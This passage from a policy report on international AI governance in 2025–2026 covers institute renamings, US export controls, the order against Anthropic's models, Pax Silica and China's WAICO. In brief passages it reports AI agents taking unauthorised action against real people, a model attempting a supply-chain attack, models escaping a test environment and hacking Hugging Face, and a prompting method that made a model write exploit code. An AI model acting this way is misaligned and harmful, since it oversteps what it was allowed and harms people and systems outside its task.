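The institute also had its own accident during a routine cyber test in 2026, when AI agents with internet access took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people rely on. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute had stopped the work, investigated and published the results (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). He listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported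 similar incidents that summer. The accident weakens the institute's authority to advise others on containment, although its published account gave other testers something to learn from.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

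Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and for severe risks this seems to have been true. His speech still included the question of how AI might undermine human control, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the institute took that possibility seriously. But the institute reduced its emphasis on social harms. Politico noticed that its website had dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare.

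Transformer's newsletter *The AI Security era has begun* interpreted the new name mainly as an attempt to please the Trump administration, and also as a return to focusing on catastrophic risk after pressure in 2023 to include bias. Both readings fit the evidence. The Trump administration disliked the word "safety", and the new name let Britain continue the same tests with Americans who would not have defended the old name.

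### The American institute and its three names

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that national security had been used to justify "censorship and regulations" for too long. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the centre's new mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for national security risks, examine foreign models for hidden access routes and other malicious behaviour, and help guard American companies against overregulation by foreign governments.

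In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The US testing body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press puts the center's allocation at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

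Funding is a poor guide to the relative influence of the two institutes. CAISSI may get a model that the better-funded British institute does not, because it works for the government with legal authority over most frontier developers and plays a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release. Its weakness is its position in Washington. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, partly because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. Six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, including Kratsios, to help run the centre.

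The change of priorities extended to outside experts. NIST had brought together companies, universities and other organisations, eventually about 280, in an AI Safety Consortium. In 2026 it dropped "safety" from that name too, as reported in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The agency had published no records of the group's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot easily tell what was lost in the change. One of the consortium's six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security.

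### The network of institutes

Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, following up the Seoul leaders' statement on safety science. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network's mission statement describes its members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

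Members have run joint tests to improve their testing methods. This was the main aim of an exercise that the British institute reported in July 2025. It tested AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Institutes need this work because small choices, such as how much computing a model may use or how strictly a grader marks its answers, can change a result enough to make two countries disagree about the same model.

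In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then both the British and the American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The United States stayed in the network while rejecting most other forms of global AI governance. The new title probably made it easier to stay, and comparing measurement methods requires Washington to give up very little.

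The network finished its first guide to best practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide explains to independent evaluators how to define what a test is for, choose suitable tasks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper records. It builds on existing publications, most notably one from NIST, so the American government still influences the shared method, even with Britain as coordinator. Smaller members contribute too. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI products, and Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help an attacker. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision that a test will inform.

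Australia is a good example of a government acquiring expertise through the network. It became a founding member a year before it had its own institute. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a briefing for ministers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gave 25 November 2025 as the date for announcing the institute. Six months later, the new institute and Britain's agreed to collaborate on best practice and share research findings. Germany, which belongs to the network only through the EU, issued a joint statement on AI safety with Britain in June 2026.

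### China's counterpart

China has no single government laboratory equivalent to the British institute. In early 2025 several leading research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in exchanges with foreign institutes. The members keep their own researchers and do their own testing. This arrangement let China offer foreign governments a counterpart without creating a new agency, but it leaves those governments less sure who can speak for the state.

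The network still has its original ten members, which do not include China. Its institutes nevertheless test Chinese models, which they can do without permission because the weights are openly released. In July 2026, the British and American bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Chinese researchers cannot examine the closed American models in the same depth. Such assessments help Washington gauge its lead but do little to build trust with Beijing.

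### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park and Yoshua Bengio leads, is the one scientific exercise that has involved both the United States and China. Britain's institute coordinated the interim edition of May 2024, which set out findings on AI's progress and risks and where researchers disagree. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate members of its advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed the February 2026 edition, but the United States seems not to have.

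A report of this kind has a different authority from a summit declaration. Governments negotiate a declaration's wording, and one determined government can have a sentence removed. Members of Bengio's panel could comment on drafts, but the researchers decided what to write. Sunak modelled the project on the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Although that procedure is slow, governments find it harder to dispute a sentence they have approved. Bengio's team gave up this advantage, which let it publish quickly and record disagreement openly.

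Governments can use the report without having agreed to it. After renaming the institute, Kyle cited the 2025 edition in a letter to Parliament to argue that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The report may face competition from a scientific panel set up by the UN.

### The letter to the prime minister

Britain's institute made its most direct intervention in diplomacy on 29 November 2026, when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had it published the next day and quoted it to a parliamentary committee. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, as reported in The Straits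 Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Their argument concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) described the evidence in detail. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays of AI work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. People were still involved in the research at both companies, and Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

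The directors thought that partial automation was dangerous too. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to check them with other AI systems, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what the models can do.

The forecast warrants caution. The directors themselves named several things that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data, and much of their evidence came from the developers' own estimates. An institute that depends on companies for its facts is in a weak position to contradict them, although here the companies' figures supported a warning that might bring them more regulation.

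Burnham used the letter to support his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. He offered other countries the institute's expertise and said it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami. The draft standards are to cover frontier model monitoring, openness about automated research and risk management. This is the clearest attempt so far to turn technical knowledge into a text for governments to discuss, but the standards would be voluntary.

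### Access that companies and Washington can withdraw

Britain's institute has no legal right to see a model. In February 2025 Kyle told The Times that the government would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory and was confident that Trump would not object. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access powers among ten gaps in British regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

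Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September 2026, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American organisations had received the model. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift, while the Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to refuse, though nobody confirmed it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani site's retelling of a Financial Times report.

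Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test either company's new models. Washington can also cut off access. In June it had temporarily barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, as IT Pro noted. The European Commission is better placed because its AI Office can demand access to a model under the AI Act.

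Britain kept some access. In December 2026 its institute reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. The testers had expected to use that test for several months, according to the Turkish TRT Haber report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences immediately. OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks earlier, with stricter safeguards than the tested version had, and British law gave the institute no power to delay the release.

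## The United States: from sponsoring safety talks to leading through access

Britain has to ask American companies for their models. The US government can tell those companies to refuse, and it also controls exports of the chips the models run on. President Joe Biden's administration used its export powers mainly against China while seeking worldwide support for common safety principles. Donald Trump's administration has rejected global rules and instead offers other governments American technology, on terms it can change at short notice.

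### Two phases of American policy

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 countries, including China, had co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to develop safeguards and testing, help poorer countries gain access to AI, and avoid systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It does not cover military AI and is not legally binding. Still, the Biden administration had put its ideas about safety to a forum in which every country has a vote. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, also offered to work with "any country or actor" committed to open, safe and secure technology in his introduction to the State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024). That November, the United States hosted the launch of the network of AI safety institutes.

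China could co-sponsor the resolution, but US export controls kept it from buying the most advanced chips. The Commerce Department imposed the controls in October 2022 and tightened them two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, said they were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make those "critical for military advantage".

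On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration extended this approach from one rival to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips, or the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose buyers could import the chips without a licence. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive ones could expect refusal. Washington was therefore already giving friendly countries different levels of access before Trump returned.

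Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule. It said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed American diplomacy, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

The White House published the replacement, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) counted over 100 federal policy actions in it, about 16 of them under the heading of international diplomacy and security. Two of its aims were to export American AI to allies and partners and to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI governance, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported. The plan warned that countries would turn to America's rivals if American companies failed to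 meet their demand. It also called for tariffs and other penalties on allies that sold China what American companies could not.

The American AI Exports Program puts the first aim into practice. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, servers, storage, cloud services, models, applications and technical standards, then selects and promotes the best. Davis Polk says the program is meant to give foreign customers a "turnkey" system and, in part, to displace rival countries' products. A government that buys the whole package would find it expensive to replace one part with a Chinese equivalent. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that American-led systems had to become "the global default".

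Trump took the US rejection of global AI rules to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, where he called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming, and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China supported the measures.

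### How access works as leverage

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, run the largest cloud services and train most frontier models. The US government's control over these technologies varies by product.

A chip is a physical object, so Washington can best control it before it ships. The exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and the licence conditions still apply once the chip is abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign-made chip that falls under American export rules remains under them even after a foreign company builds it into its own server. Washington can therefore forbid a sale between two foreign companies, if it learns of the sale.

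The developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, so a single order to the company can cut off users everywhere within hours. This is impossible with an open-weight model.

Foreign buyers of chips have to accept American supervision. Washington has approved some sales to foreign data centres subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Buyers may also have to give up Chinese alternatives. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world without permission would probably break American rules.

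The US government has not always treated China more harshly than US allies. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming refusal. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party and checks on remote users. Five months later, British and French customers lost access to an American model they had been using for three days.

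### The order against Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Since the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

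Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them succeeded, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so others can check the result.

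The government restored a group of American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described in Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Foreign governments had no part in these terms, although Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

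Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Soon afterward, at the government's request, OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved.

The order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. Foreign customers could not easily tell how much the order reflected a security judgement and how much that dispute.

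### The talks at Evian

Three days after the order, the G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France. On the first evening, several delegates talked to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cited diplomats who said the partners could be countries or companies. They would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. No European bank had yet received Mythos, although experts feared attackers might use such a model against banks.

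The leaders gave different reasons for wanting access. French President Emmanuel Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed out that the European and American financial systems are connected, so a weakness in Europe would also hurt the United States. The National (2026) quoted German Chancellor Friedrich Merz as saying that the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", though he admitted that Europe needed to catch up.

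Macron expected progress on broadening access in the following weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the leaders over lunch, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." This was an odd thing to tell most of them, since only the US government had direct authority over OpenAI.

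When Washington lifted the controls two weeks later, the Europeans no longer needed an exemption for Fable 5. Access to Mythos 5 still required a place in Anthropic's programme, which the company planned to extend to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw that access. The European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos in July and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. The Trump administration has long criticised the EU's technology laws, and Regnier seems to have expected pressure to trade them for access.

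Britain, usually a closer partner, fared little better. In September, Anthropic refused to let Britain's institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which led some officials to suspect that Washington was involved. In October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep unreleased models from the institute, and had now reversed the decision. Neither the companies nor Trump's spokespeople responded to Reuters' request for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). If the report is right, Washington restricted the institute's early access to new models and restored it within about two months.

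### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the Trump administration's main attempt to give its partnerships a lasting form. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It works through a short non-binding declaration, bilateral US agreements with partners, and joint projects. By June 2026 it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* by Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America. Bean broadly supports the initiative but found few tangible results beyond a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot project for ports in Panama and an AI partnership statement that 35 economies had signed. He also noted criticism that Canada and Mexico were absent.

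On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the nine partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) were not among the 18 countries that Biden's Diffusion Rule had exempted. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed. Membership of Trump's inner circle of partner countries therefore depends less on old alliances than on money, energy and a place in the supply chain.

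The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), says the partners should protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. It defines sensitive technologies as those whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic power over the partners. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control". They also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including ones on adopting AI in important industries and on supply-chain security.

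The partners received no promise of chips or models in return. The declaration does not deal with accidents or loss of control, so it adds little to AI safety diplomacy beyond protecting technology from theft and misuse. Beijing still took it as a hostile step. VOA (2026) paraphrased Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". It also noted that the State Department had denied any intention to isolate a particular country when it launched the initiative.

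### The rule on renting chips abroad

The limits of partnership became clear within a day of the signing. BIS released a rule on the remote use of advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries without importing any chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and National Law Review set out how the rule tries to stop this:

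1. A supplier of advanced chips has to ask who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships.
2. The supplier needs a licence if it knows, or thinks it highly probable, that the data centre will give too much computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country on an American list. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power.
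3. If the supplier needs no licence, it must warn the buyer that a later change of use will require one. A data centre that starts to serve such customers with chips it already owns must then apply itself.
4. Data centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and the American list covers 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

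The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries from which chips are especially likely to be diverted. Most exports of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence, unless the user is an American-owned company and the required monthly reports go to BIS. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials. Singapore received no exemption, although it was a founding member of Pax Silica and had just signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule also formally repealed Biden's Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had blamed for harming diplomacy, and replaced it with a shorter list of restricted countries.

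The remote-access rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign of a split inside the government. A successful court challenge or a shift in the agencies' views could therefore change the terms again.

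### The argument for an American lead

Trump's officials see international AI regulation as a threat to national independence, and the Action Plan treats international bodies as places where China may gain influence. The officials prefer national rules and want the United States to have a large lead in AI. Trump told Axios, "We are leading everybody by a lot."

The June order partly supports this view. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and by the end of the month Anthropic had trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in over 99% of cases. No summit has changed a model's safeguards so quickly, and a global regulator that needed many governments' consent would have struggled to act as fast. But if weaker models could do the same thing, the order probably removed little danger. It also took a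 popular product away from the public on evidence that the government never published. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules.

A lead can also give defenders more time. If the first model able to find serious software flaws is American and closed, its developer can give it to defenders before attackers have anything similar. Britain's institute estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability. That is long enough to repair many flaws, but only for organisations with access. Leaving out European banks gives them less time to prepare, and von der Leyen's point about connected financial systems suggests that American banks would be harmed too.

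The argument is weakest on accidents, because a country's lead over its rivals does not make its own systems easier to control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Anthropic and Google have also disclosed safety incidents. National rules have so far relied heavily on voluntary cooperation, although in October Trump's new AI task force told developers they must report security incidents involving their models. The administration may be moving towards stricter national rules while still rejecting global ones.

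### What unpredictable access costs

Critics say the United States is undermining its own aim of making American systems the default. Helberg has accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash", and Europeans made much the same complaint about Washington in June. Whiting (2026), in *AI showdown at G7*, reported that fears of an American "kill switch" had rarely felt more real. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it would benefit if they did.

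Partners seem to want their own systems. The European Commission has planned AI "gigafactories", large computing centres under European control, and proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. These plans were under way before the June order, so the order can at most have strengthened the case for them. Stargardter noted that critics put Europe years behind its American rivals. But governments have stayed aligned with the United States. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force.

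Chinese models, many of them open-weight and cheap or free, are the quicker alternative for countries that cannot build their own. On 17 June, as the G7 discussed trusted partners, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new AI cooperation organisation, WAICO. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) contrasted the two offers. By November, WAICO had 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries that the new chip rule singles out. Membership alone is weak evidence that a government has switched to Chinese technology. Chinese suppliers could also use countries' dependence on them as leverage.

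Most of the evidence so far suggests that countries are hedging. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* (2026), an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance days after signing the San Francisco Declaration. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promoted cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

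## China builds its own institutions

China proposed WAICO, an organisation in Shanghai, in July 2025 and founded it with 28 other countries a year later. Governments that want an alternative to Washington's terms can join. WAICO deals mainly with access to AI and common technical standards. Over the same period, China's leaders began to speak more openly about the risk of losing control of AI, and specialists disagree about why.

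### From an initiative to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. It called for human control of AI and for testing that matches the level of risk, and it opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries. Chinese diplomats have presented safety and equal access together ever since.

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and equipment needed for AI. It passed without a vote, with American support and more than 140 co-sponsors. Three months earlier, China had backed the American resolution on safe AI. Neither resolution covers military AI or is legally binding. The Chinese resolution also calls on governments to provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment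 for AI, a phrase China can quote against American chip controls.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to counter Chinese influence in international AI bodies (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). He also presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Carnegie (2026) describes as a thirteen-point road map that emphasises collaboration between governments on subjects including safety and infrastructure. Xi promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

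Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony and told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the 2023 initiative had supported talks on a new institution within the UN framework, whereas WAICO is an independent body headquartered in China.

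### What the agreement sets up

The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Kazakhstan's official explanation for joining, as summarised by the legal news site Zakon.kz, describes WAICO's work as limited to civilian AI and mentions common approaches to governance, standards and safe development. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of post-Soviet telecoms administrations, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

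WAICO has two main organs, a Council of members that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can set up working groups and admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, so a wary government could attend without joining. The Chinese ministry's summary does not explain how the Council votes or how members share costs. Both points matter because one member has far more money and technology than most of the others.

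A country that signs the agreement becomes a full party only after it ratifies or accepts the text under its own law. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published by Beijing Daily. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China was the first country to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running, the financial news outlet Yicai reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives such notices.

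The Russian business site Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November. It gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

The agreement is a treaty, so it has more legal force than any of the summit declarations, but its known obligations concern the organisation itself. None of WAICO's published functions involves inspecting developers, licensing models or enforcing capability thresholds. It therefore cannot make DeepSeek, Moonshot or OpenAI test a model before release. DeepSeek and Moonshot answer to Chinese regulators.

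WAICO could still have influence through standards. If dozens of ministries write the same technical standard into their purchasing rules, suppliers have to meet it, which favours companies whose products already do. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation does not need authority to shape how countries use AI. Capelouto (2026), in *Token diplomacy*, noted that Chinese companies had already helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries adopted, and that Beijing had led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving. In WAICO, China would not have to persuade Americans or Europeans first, but a standard agreed without them would have less effect in the richest markets.

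### Who joined and who stayed out

The Russian news site 360.ru listed the 29 original signatories. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
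| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Guo counted 38 founding members on 9 November. No G7 or EU country joined in July, nor did India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, only China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed in Shanghai in July.

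Some members are close political partners of Beijing, but not all are adversaries of the United States. Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes, and Kazakhstan to Pax Silica. One contributor to a collection of expert views from CEIAS, a Slovakia-based think tank on Asia, worried that by signing, Serbia, a European state, was lending early legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based AI governance.

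The WAICO agreement sets no conditions on a member's political system or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The same report says that at the members' first meeting, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair access to computing power and models. Iran also urged governments to counter military uses of AI, and blamed AI-assisted strikes by the United States and Israel for the deaths of schoolchildren in Minab. Such arguments could easily pull WAICO away from its civilian purpose, and they make it harder for US allies to join.

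China has nevertheless invited the United States to join WAICO. Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, made the invitation in a People's Daily article before the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The United States was very unlikely to accept, but the invitation let Beijing present its organisation as open to everyone and Washington as the absent party.

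### What Beijing offers developing countries

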